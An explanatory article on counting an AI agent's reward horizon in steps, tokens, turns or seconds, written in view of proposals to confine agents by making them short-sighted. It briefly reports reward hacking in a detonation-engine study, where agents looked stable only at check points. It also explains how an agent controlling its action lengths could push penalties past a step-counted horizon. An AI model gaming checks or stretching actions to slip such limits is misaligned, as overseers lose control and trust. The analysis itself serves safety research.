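# Counting an AI agent's horizon in steps, episodes or events instead of seconds

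## What does a reinforcement-learning horizon count?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number that the designer attaches to outcomes. An agent's horizon is how far ahead those rewards count when it chooses what to do, measured in decisions rather than in units of time such as weeks or years. Several proposals for making AI systems safer by making them short-sighted have taken this unit from reinforcement learning, and whether a short horizon confines a system depends partly on what unit the horizon is measured in.

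Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook sets out the basic model in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent receives a description of the current state of its environment, which is everything outside the agent, and selects an action. The environment responds with a reward and a new state. Each such round is a *step*, and the index t = 0, 1, 2, … numbers the steps. A dynamics function gives the probability of every possible next state and reward for each state and action. The model has no separate variable for elapsed time.

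The chapter notes that steps "need not refer to fixed intervals of real time". An action may be setting the voltage on a robot arm's motor or deciding to go to graduate school. In the chapter's golf example, each stroke gives a reward of −1 until the ball is in the hole, so the value of a position is minus the number of strokes still needed. The time a player spends studying a putt does not affect the score.

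The software works this way too. Gymnasium is an open-source library that provides a standard interface between learning programs and simulated environments. Its "step" function carries out one action and is the only thing that moves the simulation forward (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Gymnasium*), so the simulated world doesn't change between calls, however long the agent computes. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setting as one where the environment stays paused indefinitely and thinking carries no penalty. In conventional training of agents built on language models, the environment also stands still while the model writes out its reasoning, until an action or a tool call arrives (*Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, 2026).

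Real-time reinforcement learning is the exception. In the protocol of Muppidi and colleagues, the game advances by one frame at fixed intervals whether or not the agent has chosen an action, and a fallback action, typically doing nothing, fills any gap. Their Pac-Man agent can spend up to four frames planning a move while a quick reflex policy steers and the ghosts keep moving. The agent's objective still adds up rewards frame by frame, but because every frame lasts equally long, counting frames also measures elapsed time.

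### Adding up the rewards

Some tasks, such as a game or a trip through a maze, have a natural end. Each run of such a task is an *episode*. It finishes in a terminal state, the environment resets, and the next episode starts independently of how the last one went. The agent learns to maximise the expected *return*, which in the simplest case is the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the episode. If a controller receives a reward of 1 for every step on which it keeps a pole balanced, its return is the number of steps before the pole falls. A controller that keeps the pole up for ten seconds gets a return of 500 if it acts fifty times a second, but only 100 over the same time if it acts ten times a second.

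Other tasks have no natural end, and there the plain sum can grow without limit. The usual remedy is a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each further step of delay. If R₁ is the reward that follows the current action, R₂ the next one and so on, the discounted return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The exponents count steps. With γ = 0, only R₁ matters, and the textbook calls such an agent "myopic". Proposals to train AI systems one step at a time build on this case. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more far-sighted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, also lists problems in which the objective is the long-run average reward. The idea of a horizon doesn't apply to these problems, because distant rewards count as much as near ones.

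### Cutoffs and fading weights

A designer can limit an agent's horizon by cutting off the sum of rewards at a fixed step or by giving later rewards progressively less weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines the cutoff as a finite horizon m, where rewards after step m have no weight in the agent's objective.

A hard cutoff can be set at a fixed step, as Leike's is, or move with the agent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses an H-step return, which adds up the next H rewards from the agent's current step. An agent with a fixed deadline has fewer rewards left to gain as the deadline approaches, while an agent with a moving window of ten steps always has ten rewards ahead to count. In the moving window, the eleventh reward has no weight at first but gains some one step later, so the agent's ranking of two plans can reverse just because a step has passed.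 Leike avoids such reversals by tying each weight to the step at which the reward arrives, regardless of the current step.

A discount factor above zero gives every future reward some weight, however distant. If every step brings a reward of 1, the return is G = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Everything after the first term equals γ times the whole, so G = 1 + γG, which gives G = 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 that is 100, so the endless discounted stream is worth as much as 100 undiscounted rewards. For this reason, people often say that such an agent has an *effective horizon* of 1/(1 − γ) steps. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) offer this as a rule of thumb in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, and say that rewards further away have little influence.

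With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps. The share of the total discount weight that remains after k steps is γᵏ, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so more than a third of the weight lies beyond the effective horizon.

Leike gives a stricter measure, which starts from the share that one is willing to neglect. The ε-effective horizon (ε is epsilon) is the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the weight remains. The condition is γᵏ ≤ ε. Taking logarithms, which are negative here and so turn the inequality round, gives k ≥ log ε / log γ, and since steps come whole,

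H(ε) = ⌈log ε / log γ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 the quotient is 458.2, so 459 steps must pass before only 1% of the weight is left.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, that last 1% means that all the rewards after step 459 together add less than 1 to a return that can reach 100. *A Model-Free Universal AI* states the general bound that cutting the sum off at the effective horizon changes the normalised return by no more than the chosen fraction. But this bound depends on the cap on rewards. Without a cap, a reward that comes 459 steps later outweighs an immediate reward if it is 101 times as large. For anyone who hopes to confine an agent, the main difference between a discount and a hard cutoff is that a discount gives distant outcomes little weight but still lets them decide a choice if the reward is large enough, while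 a hard cutoff gives outcomes beyond it no weight.

### From steps to seconds

A horizon in clock time is the number of steps multiplied by the duration of each step. Tallec and colleagues call the step count algorithmic time and the clock time physical time. For γ = 0.99, the conversion is as follows.

| Measure of the horizon | Steps | At 60 decisions a second | At one decision a day |
|---|---|---|---|
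| 1/(1 − γ) | 100 | 1.7 seconds | 100 days |
| 1% of the weight left | 459 | 7.7 seconds | 459 days |

So the same discount factor gives one agent a horizon of under two seconds and another a horizon of over three months.

*Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) calculates an effective horizon of 100 trading days for an investor who adjusts a portfolio every trading day with γ = 0.99. For weekly adjustments, it uses γ = 0.95 and gets 20 weeks. At five trading days to the week, both horizons cover the same calendar time, though the first is 100 steps and the second is 20. They match only because the weekly investor has a lower γ. Weekends add nothing to the daily investor's count because no decisions are made on them.

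Developers who need a horizon in seconds convert it from steps themselves. OpenAI Five, the system that defeated the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, chose an action on every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames a second, so each step lasted 0.133 seconds. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) divide this duration by 1 − γ, which gives a horizon of 180 seconds for a γ of about 0.9993. When they resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons, up to 6 to 12 minutes, it won more often, though the gains diminished.

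These are seconds of game time. Training games ran at roughly half speed, so a three-minute horizon took about six minutes of real time, but the agent's objective was the same as at full speed.

### What a horizon leaves alone

Suppose a homeowner hires a gardener for a week, allows him ten new plants, and pays him on Friday according to how the garden looks that day. One of the plants is bamboo, which looks good on Friday but spreads into the neighbour's lawn over the next decade. Friday is the gardener's *reward horizon*, the point up to which results affect his pay. The ten plants are his *action budget*, a cap on how much he may do, regardless of what his pay depends on. The spreading roots are an *effect in the world*, which continues without further action by anyone.

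Neither the size of the allowance nor the date of payday changes how bamboo grows. If the owner cuts the allowance to one plant, the gardener can still choose bamboo, and it will still spread. If she moves payday to the tenth year, he has a reason to plant lavender instead, though he can still put in ten plants.

The discount factor and the cutoff m appear in the return but not in the dynamics function, which determines what follows from an action. A shorter reward horizon can therefore change an agent's effects only by changing which actions it learns to take. If the action that yields the most reward within the horizon has long-lasting consequences, the horizon does not shorten them.

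Reward horizon and action budget are easier to confuse, since both are usually given as a number of steps. Gymnasium separates two ways an episode can stop. *Termination* depends on the state the agent has reached, such as success or failure at the task. *Truncation* is a stop after a preset number of steps. (Gymnasium calls the component that imposes it TimeLimit, although it counts steps.) Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a race over a set number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the agent should drive those laps as fast as possible, even if the car would have crashed just past the line. If the finish counts as truncation, the learning algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that further driving would have brought, so the agent learns to drive more slowly and safely, as though the race went on. The agent drives the same number of laps either way, so the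 budget is identical and only the reward horizon differs. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes treating a training limit as a real ending as a common mistake.

In OpenAI Five, the reward horizon was much shorter than the game. A game of about 45 minutes gave the agent some 20,000 steps, and a horizon of 180 seconds spans about 1,350 of them. Berner and colleagues also rewarded intermediate gains, such as collecting resources, and found these extra signals important for successful training. They probably helped an agent with a three-minute horizon play a much longer game, because gathering resources earns reward immediately and also makes the agent better placed to win half an hour later. An agent with a short reward horizon can still act in ways that benefit it much later, provided that something nearby earns reward for doing so.

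Effects are the easiest of the three to overlook in a simulator, because the reset at the end of an episode erases them. Effects on the neighbour's lawn remain after the episode ends.

A time limit on an AI agent can loosen as AI gets faster. Suppose a rule confines an agent to results within the next hour. An hour holds 60 decisions for an agent that acts once a minute and 216,000 for one that acts sixty times a second. If AI also speeds up the processes around the agent, such as trading or software development, more happens within the hour whether or not the agent does anything, so the rule becomes looser without anyone changing it. A limit in steps avoids this only if the agent and its surroundings speed up together. If both run twice as fast, a hundred steps take half as long and contain as much as before. But if the surroundings run a hundred times faster and the agent still decides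 once a minute, a hundred times as many events happen between one decision and the next. Would a limit in steps, episodes or events confine an agent better than a limit in seconds, and would it confine the agent's rewards, its actions or the consequences of those actions?

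## What happens to a horizon counted in steps when the length of a step changes?

A horizon of 100 steps covers less time when each step is shorter, and engineers change the length of a step for reasons unrelated to horizons. Łyskawa and Wawrzyński (2021), in *ACERAC*, point out that the simulated robots researchers usually use to test learning algorithms act 20 to 60 times a second, while real robots typically act 200 to 500 times a second and sometimes 1,000. If an engineer raises the rate tenfold without changing the discount factor, the agent's horizon is the same number of steps but a tenth as long in seconds.

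### Keeping the horizon fixed in seconds

Tallec and colleagues study systems that run continuously, such as a swinging pendulum, which an agent observes and steers once every δt seconds (δ is delta, and δt is a short stretch of time). If k is the algorithmic time, the number of steps so far, then the physical time is

t = k · δt

Let γ now stand for the discount per second. A reward that arrives t seconds from now should have the weight γᵗ, however finely the agent divides up those seconds. Since t = k · δt, this weight is γ^(k·δt), which equals (γ^δt)ᵏ. Each step therefore has to multiply the weight by

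γ_δt = γ^δt

where γ_δt is the discount per step.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per step has an effective horizon of 100 steps, which covers about 10 seconds if each step lasts 0.1 seconds. If the steps shrink to 0.01 seconds and the discount factor stays at 0.99, the horizon covers 1 second. To restore the 10 seconds, ten new steps must discount as much as one old step did, so the new factor is 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999, and the effective horizon is about 1,000 steps. Łyskawa and Wawrzyński made this correction in their experiments when they cut the steps to a third and then a tenth of their original length.

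Rewards need a similar correction. The pole-balancing controller earns 1 per step, so it collects more reward in the same time by acting more often. Tallec and colleagues multiply each reward by the length of its step in seconds, so ten seconds of balancing earn 10 regardless of the number of steps.

A designer can also choose the horizon first and calculate the discount from it. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, trained agents on a simulated engine in which detonation waves run round a ring-shaped chamber. The agents adjust the fuel injection pressure to change the number of waves. The team chose a physical horizon T and set γ = 1 − δt/T, where δt is the length of a step, so that the effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, multiplied by δt, equals T. One agent, which sets a single pressure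 for the whole chamber, acts every 10 time units and has a horizon of 100 time units, so its γ is 0.9. A time unit is about 49 millionths of a second in a laboratory-sized engine, so this agent looks ahead about five thousandths of a second.

Other agents in the study set the pressure separately in 16 segments of the chamber. They all had a horizon of 10 time units, with steps of between 0.25 and 8 units, so γ ranged from 0.975 down to 0.2. Holme and colleagues found that agents trained better this way than with the same γ for all step lengths. But these agents have the same horizon only by the 1/(1 − γ) rule of thumb. The agent with the shortest steps gives a reward 40 time units away a weight of 0.975¹⁶⁰, or about 0.017, while the agent with the longest steps gives it 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. Under the rule γ^δt, both would give it the same weight. The two rules nearly agree when steps are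 short compared with the horizon, but differ more as steps get longer.

### Why rescaling is not enough

The corrected discount gives the agent nearly the same objective at every step length, but as steps get shorter the agent may no longer be able to learn it, because each action has less effect on the return. A driver who holds the wheel the wrong way for ten seconds leaves the road, while one who does so for a hundredth of a second and then steers well loses almost nothing.

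This undermines Q-learning, a widely used family of algorithms. A Q-learning agent estimates a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which is the return it can expect if it takes that action now and then follows its policy, its rule for choosing actions. It picks the action with the highest Q. A second number, V(s), is the return it can expect if it follows the policy from the start. Tallec and colleagues prove that

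Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt)

where O(δt) stands for a difference that shrinks at least in proportion to the step length. The proof takes apart the return from one action. The reward earned during the step is proportional to δt. The state at the end of the step differs from the present one by an amount proportional to δt, so its value does too, provided that V changes smoothly from state to state. The discount γ^δt also differs from 1 by an amount roughly proportional to δt. Nothing else separates Q from V, whichever action the agent takes. In the limit of continuous time, all actions in a state have the same Q, and the agent cannot use it to choose between them.

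When steps are short but finite, actions still differ in Q, but the differences can be smaller than the errors of the neural network that estimates Q. Suppose that holding a bad action for a full second reduces the return by 1. Holding it for 0.1 seconds reduces the return by about 0.1, and holding it for 0.001 seconds reduces it by about 0.001. A network with errors of around 0.02 can usually identify the bad action when it lasts 0.1 seconds, but when it lasts 0.001 seconds the network's ranking of the actions is close to random. Raising γ doesn't help, because the difference is small due to the action's short duration, not the discount.

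The remedy builds on an idea that Baird published in 1994. One network learns V, and another learns the *advantage*,

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / δt

which is the gain or loss per second from choosing a particular action. Dividing by δt cancels the shrinkage. In the example, the bad action has an advantage of about −1 at both step lengths, so a network can learn it equally well. Tallec and colleagues call their algorithm Deep Advantage Updating.

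Two other parts of the training also had to change. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the networks' parameters, has to shrink in proportion to δt. If it shrinks faster, the parameters stay at their starting values in the limit, and if it shrinks more slowly, they can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short time. Exploration fails at short steps if the agent picks a new random action at each one, because the actions average out. The algorithm instead uses noise that drifts, so that the agent pushes in one direction long enough to see the effect.

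Tallec and colleagues tested the algorithm on five simulated control tasks, with five runs for each setting. They compared it with standard Q-learning methods.

| Task | Step lengths tested (seconds) | Deep Advantage Updating | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 to 0.0005 | Robust | More erratic at short steps |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.01 to 0.001 | Robust | Varied with step length |
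| Ant | 0.05 to 0.002 | Robust | Worse at short steps |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.05 to 0.002 | Not clearly robust | Worse at short steps |
| Cartpole | 0.01 to 0.0005 | Too noisy to judge | Too noisy to judge |

Every agent, including those using the standard methods, had a discount of 0.8 per second, correctly rescaled for its step length. At the shortest steps, this gave an effective horizon of about 9,000 steps. A shrinking horizon therefore does not explain why the standard methods failed. On Half-Cheetah, the new algorithm may have struggled because the simulated animal can settle into very different gaits, such as walking on its head or on its back. The value of a state then jumps at the boundary between gaits, but the theorem assumes that it changes smoothly.

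The remedy's version for continuous actions performed poorly when Łyskawa and Wawrzyński ran the original code on four simulated robots in a different simulator. Four of the five tasks in the original paper used that version, though Łyskawa and Wawrzyński mistakenly wrote that the paper contained no experiments on it. Their own algorithm, which makes successive actions resemble each other, did best or tied for best in 8 of 12 combinations of robot and step length. Some of the highest rewards came with the shortest steps, apparently because those robots need very fast corrections. So short steps can help an agent if its learning algorithm can handle them.

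Policy-gradient algorithms, the other main family, adjust the policy directly and don't need to rank actions by Q, but short steps cause trouble for them too. Park, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse the estimate that tells such an algorithm which way to adjust. If the environment has some randomness of its own, the variance of the basic estimate is at least

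T · c / (δ · σ²)

where T is the length of a run in seconds, δ the step length, σ² the smallest variance in the agent's random exploration, and c the least variance that the environment adds to the return. Halving the step doubles this lower bound. Practitioners use tricks to reduce the variance, but Park and colleagues expect it to explode all the same as steps shrink.

In the detonation engine, step length made a large difference even when the horizon in physical time stayed the same. With a horizon of 10 time units, a single agent controlling segments fixed in place succeeded in 70.7% of trials when it acted every 0.25 units, but in only 8.3% when it acted once per unit. A wave circles the chamber in about 3.7 units, so a slow agent cannot keep its pressure pattern lined up with the waves. Holme and colleagues then let the pattern travel with the waves between decisions, so the agent needed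 fewer decisions. That agent succeeded in 73% to 100% of trials, depending on the step length, even when it acted only once every 8 units.

A designer who hopes to confine an agent therefore can't rely on the horizon alone, even correctly converted into seconds, because what the agent learns to do also depends on the step length and the content of an action.

### When steps differ in length

Park and colleagues avoid the problem of short steps by letting one action last for many of them. Their agent chooses an action and a region of nearby states, then repeats the action until the system leaves that region. On eight simulated tasks, it beat Deep Advantage Updating in most cases and made about 17.6 times fewer decisions on average at the shortest step lengths. But its decisions come at irregular intervals, so there is no single step length to put into γ^δt.

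Irregular steps also expose a flaw in the usual return, which gives the first reward full weight. In a physical system, the reward normally arrives at the end of the step, with the next observation. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the usual return therefore discounts each reward as if it arrived at the start of its step. They correct this by starting to discount one step earlier. If the first two steps last Δ₁ and Δ₂ seconds, the first reward gets the weight γ^Δ₁ and the second γ^(Δ₁+Δ₂).

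If all steps are equally long, the correction multiplies every return by the same factor and leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. If the lengths vary, the factor varies too, and the ranking of two plans can change. De Asis and Sutton tested the correction on a simulated servo motor that had to reach a target. The steps had an intended length of 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds, with random variation, and one step in a hundred lasted about a second, like a dropped connection. Under the usual return, an outcome that arrives after one of these one-second gaps counts as fully as one that arrives at once. With both versions well tuned, the corrected return never did worse than the usual one and sometimes did much better, and the benefit grew with the length of the steps.

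The general model for actions of unequal length is the *semi-Markov decision process*. For each state and action, it gives the joint probability of the next state and the time before the agent can act again. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this timing as explicit in the semi-Markov model and abstracted away in an ordinary Markov decision process. The semi-Markov model suits a robot that can roll forward for half a second or five seconds, or a language model whose calls to external tools take anywhere from a second to an hour.

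Bradtke and Duff extended Q-learning to such processes in 1994. According to *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022), the original theory did not describe what happens while an extended action runs. *Options*, which De Asis and Sutton trace to work by Sutton and colleagues in 1999, are extended actions made of ordinary steps. An agent that can observe these steps can discount each reward according to when it arrives. De Asis and Sutton's correction is for agents that cannot observe these steps and know only how long the action took.

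Designers usually make the discount depend on how long the action takes. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* raises γ to the power N, the number of basic time steps the action took. *Piecewise Affine Dynamical Models of Timed Petri Nets* (2020) uses a common choice for continuous time, e^(−αt), where t is how long the action holds the system and α sets how fast the weight fades. This equals a per-second discount of γ = e^(−α).

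Some designers discount by the number of decisions even though their agents' actions differ in length. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robot Navigation with Adaptive Forward Simulation Time* (2021), each of the robot's actions has its own duration, but the stated objective weights the reward from decision i by γⁱ, however much time has passed. This gives the agent a reason to prefer long actions, although the formula looks almost the same as one that discounts by time.

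### The incentive towards long actions

Suppose an agent can reach a reward of 1 in ten seconds, either by one ten-second action or by ten one-second actions. With a discount of 0.9 per decision, the single long action is worth 0.9, and the ten short ones are worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With a discount of 0.9 per second, both are worth about 0.35.

These figures discount each reward up to the time it arrives. The usual return discounts it only up to the start of the action that led to it, which can bring back the preference for long actions even when the discount is per second. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a paper on assigning jobs to machines, gives each reward the weight γ^(t_k), where t_k is the time of the decision that led to it. The ten-second action starts at time 0, so its reward gets full weight. The last of the ten short actions starts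 after nine seconds, so its reward gets a weight of 0.9⁹.

| How the discount of 0.9 applies | One ten-second action | Ten one-second actions |
|---|---|---|
| Per decision, up to the reward's arrival | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Per decision, first reward at full weight | 1 | 0.39 |
| Per second, up to the last decision | 1 | 0.39 |
| Per second, up to the reward's arrival | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Only the last rule removes the preference. Under each of the others, the long action is worth about 2.6 times as much as the ten short ones.

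An agent that commits to a ten-second action cannot react to anything until the action ends, but a discount per decision can still make it prefer the long action to ten short ones. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 per decision, the ten short actions are certain to reach the reward, and the long one succeeds with probability p. The agent prefers the long action when 0.9p is greater than 0.35, or p is above 39%, so it would accept a 60% chance of failure to save nine decisions. With a discount per second until the reward arrives, it would always choose the ten short actions, because they take the same total time and allow corrections.

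Penalties give the agent the opposite incentive, to take shorter actions. Suppose a penalty of −1 will arrive in ten seconds whatever the agent does. With a discount of 0.9 per decision, the penalty counts as −0.9 if the agent fills the time with one action, −0.35 if it makes ten decisions, and almost nothing if it makes a hundred. With a hard cutoff after ten steps, eleven short actions are enough to put the penalty beyond the horizon. An agent that controls the length of its actions can therefore make rewards fewer steps away and penalties more steps away without changing when either happens.

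Even a myopic agent (γ = 0) has a reason to prefer longer actions. If reward builds up at 1 per second while an action runs, a one-second action earns 1 and a ten-second action earns 10, so the agent picks the longest action available. Park and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their agent, when balancing a slow-moving pendulum, drifts towards longer actions early in training. Immediate rewards dominate at that stage, and all the reward the agent collects while repeating an action counts as immediate. When the pendulum moves fast, long actions let it fall, so the agent learns to use short ones.

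Longer steps also leave more time between checks on the agent's behaviour. In early versions of the engine study, some agents earned high rewards with waves that looked regular at the end of each action but were irregular in between. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Holme and colleagues dealt with it by judging the stability of the waves over the whole action.

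A horizon counted in steps limits how far ahead in time an agent looks only if someone other than the agent fixes or caps the length of a step. A hard cutoff after ten steps reaches at most 100 seconds ahead if actions can last up to ten seconds, but up to ten weeks if they can last a week. Park and colleagues capped the duration of actions, but their aims were stable training and a fair comparison with an earlier method. An action budget has the same weakness, since ten actions of a week each also take ten weeks. Discounting per second doesn't fix this, because it changes only what the agent is rewarded for.

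Discounting per second up to the reward's arrival removes the agent's motive to stretch or split actions. But it also makes the limit one on clock time again, and that limit becomes looser as AI speeds up the world around the agent. To avoid both problems, a designer could count the ticks of a clock she controls, as the MAXQ method counts basic time steps, and make it tick faster when the agent's surroundings speed up. The agent could then make its actions longer or shorter without changing how many ticks separate it from a reward.

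## What is a step for an agent built on a language model?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to a harness, software that runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results. For example, if someone asks the agent to fix a bug, the model writes a command to open a file, the harness returns the contents, the model writes another command, and so on until the model writes a final answer. Each complete message or command from the model is a *turn*, and the whole run from request to final answer is an episode. Researchers have variously defined a step as a token, a turn or an entire episode.

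*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts each token as an action. The environment only adds the token to the text so far, and the episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a maximum length. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the turn as the action, because the environment does not respond until the model has finished its message. GRPO, the training algorithm that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular, uses the largest unit. According to Chen and colleagues, GRPO and its successors treat a whole response as one action. These algorithms have the model answer the same prompt several times, compare the rewards, and give every token in an answer the same credit.

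### One run, three step counts

In both papers, γ is 1 and the agent gets a single reward at the end of the run, so the return equals that reward however many steps come before it. Ren and colleagues prove that counting in tokens and counting in turns give the same return under these conditions if the stopping rules are also the same. The agent's reward horizon is the whole run. A maximum length is therefore both an action budget and a reward cutoff, since the agent can neither act nor receive reward after it.

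If γ is below 1, the choice of unit greatly affects the weight of a delayed reward. For example, a run might have 40 turns of 500 tokens each, or 20,000 tokens, with one reward at the end and γ = 0.999. The reward's weight at the first step is 0.999¹⁹⁹⁹⁹, or about 2 in a billion, if each token is a step, and 0.999³⁹, or about 0.96, if each turn is a step.

| Step | Steps in the run | Weight of the final reward at the start (γ = 0.999) | What the final reward reinforces if γ = 0 |
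|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 20,000 | 0.000000002 | The last token |
| Turn | 40 | 0.96 | The last turn |
| Whole run | 1 | 1 | Everything in the run |

If the discount applies per token, the effective horizon of 1,000 steps covers two turns, so the agent has almost no reason to start the task well. Applying the discount per turn instead extends the horizon to 1,000 turns, as many as in 25 such runs. A designer counting in tokens would need a γ of 0.999^(1/500), or about 0.999998, to get roughly the same weights as the per-turn discount.

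The last column of the table matters for proposals to make agents myopic by setting γ to 0. If a step is a turn, the agent has no reason to prepare in earlier turns for the reward at the end of the run. If a step is the whole run, γ = 0 changes nothing, and the agent still learns to plan all 40 turns towards the final reward.

Some training methods use fading weights even though γ is 1. The algorithm of Ren and colleagues assigns credit for the final reward to turns and tokens, and a setting called λ (lambda) determines how fast that credit fades with distance. The algorithm multiplies credit by 0.80 for each turn of distance and, within a turn, by 0.95 for each token. By the 1/(1 − λ) rule, these factors give ranges of five turns and twenty tokens. But λ does not shorten the agent's reward horizon. A second network learns to predict the final reward from any point in the run, and its predictions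 allow an action to receive credit for improving the agent's prospects even when the reward is far more than five turns away.

In one training run of a search agent, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the network's predictions within an episode. The turn is therefore a natural unit for such an agent, because its prospects seem to change mostly when it receives a response from the environment.

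A designer can also make the reward depend on the number of tokens. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) defines the horizon as a token budget H. The agent earns 1 for every token from its first correct solution to the end of the budget, so a solution at token T earns H − T + 1. With a budget of 20,000 tokens, a solution at token 5,000 earns 15,001, and one at token 15,000 earns 5,001. A single fixed reward at the end would be the same for both. The per-token reward gives the agent a reason to use fewer tokens, but if the agent had tools, waiting hours for one to respond would not reduce its reward.

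### Six hours that no count registers

How long the 40-turn run takes depends partly on the hardware. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives example times for writing 200 tokens of code: 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service with network delays, and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At those speeds, writing 20,000 tokens takes about 7, 13 or 33 minutes.

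Now suppose one of the 40 turns is a command to run software tests, which takes six hours. The run still has 20,000 tokens, 40 turns and one episode. Even if the tests return a long log, the token count stays the same, because only tokens the model writes count as actions. The delay also doesn't change the weight of the final reward at any step. Discounting by elapsed time, as designers usually do in semi-Markov models, would account for the delay.

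### Can the agent keep track of time itself?

A designer can't simply tell an agent built on a language model to stop after an hour, because the model can't track time on its own. According to Garikaparthi, it has learned from its training data how long tasks take people, and developers can put the current time into its input, but it has no access to its own speed or to the time that passes while it writes.

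To see how well models manage without this information, he asked four of them to estimate how long they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The medians for two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with it. On six longer tasks with tools, estimates were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. After runs that took ten minutes, GPT-4o estimated that they had taken 30 seconds. Six tasks are a small sample, but they most resemble the 40-turn run.

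However, a model can judge duration from the amount of text. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, call this the Token-Time Hypothesis. They showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot answers, told them the writing speed was constant, and asked which answer in each pair had taken longer to write. The models chose correctly in 67% to 92% of cases, and in 93% to 100% when they also saw the token counts.

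The team then added timestamps showing that the answer with more tokens had taken less time. Two models trained for reasoning still followed the timestamps in 94% and 99% of cases. Two other large models did so in less than half of cases, and the two smallest in 16% and 13%.

In another of their experiments, models had to find a bomb on an 8-by-8 grid before it exploded. The models saw the remaining seconds at every step, and some wrote less as time ran out. But the game measured time in tokens. For example, 500 tokens of reasoning took 5 seconds off the clock. The experiment therefore shows that some models use fewer tokens when they see a countdown, but it doesn't test whether they notice real time passing.

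The conversion from tokens to time also works only while the model is writing. Wang and colleagues note that a model cannot tell from a message's length how long the user spent on it, since a user may think for a long time before typing a few words or paste a long passage in an instant. Similarly, a model cannot tell from a one-line result that a tool call took six hours. The study by Wang and colleagues included no commercial models.

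*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models take account of the time between messages. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations, each in three versions with different time gaps before the user's last question. The agent can answer from information it looked up earlier or call a tool to look again. A stock price goes out of date within seconds or minutes, while a published regulation may stay the same for years. At least five people judged what the agent should do in each case, and the team kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly favored one option.

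The score is the average of two accuracies, one on cases where people wanted a new look-up and one on cases where they didn't, so guessing gives 50%. Of 18 models, the best scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. Timestamps made most models look things up more often, whether or not people thought it necessary.

Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models use the number of turns to roughly judge how old information is. In the 40-turn run, an agent that did this might re-check a fact it had looked up ten quick turns ago, yet rely on a price from just before the six-hour tool call because only one turn had passed.

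Training can reduce the problem. After the team fine-tuned open models of up to 8 billion parameters on some of the scenarios, the models scored much higher on the others. This evidence is limited because GPT-4o generated the conversations from hand-written examples and the time gaps existed only as timestamps.

The most direct and most recent test is *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which gave three agents 222 tasks, including coding, computer use and research, and told them to work for a set time. Each agent did every task three times, with a different requested duration each time. The requested durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. A timer outside the agent's sandbox measured each run, and the agents could check a clock. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested duration.

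| Agent | Runs on time | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | Typical error in recalling a run's length without time cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 1.9 times | Factor of about 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 5.0 times | Factor of 5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 12.1 times | Factor of about 2.6 |

Some current agents can keep to a requested duration fairly well, but they seem to depend on time cues in their input. For 23 tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents how long a finished run had taken. When the record of the run contained timestamps and the durations of tool calls, Sol's estimates were typically within 7%. Without these cues, they were wrong by a factor of 5.4. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from runs where they answered exam-style questions. On the other tasks, Sol was typically wrong by a factor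 of 1.7 and Astra by 1.4.

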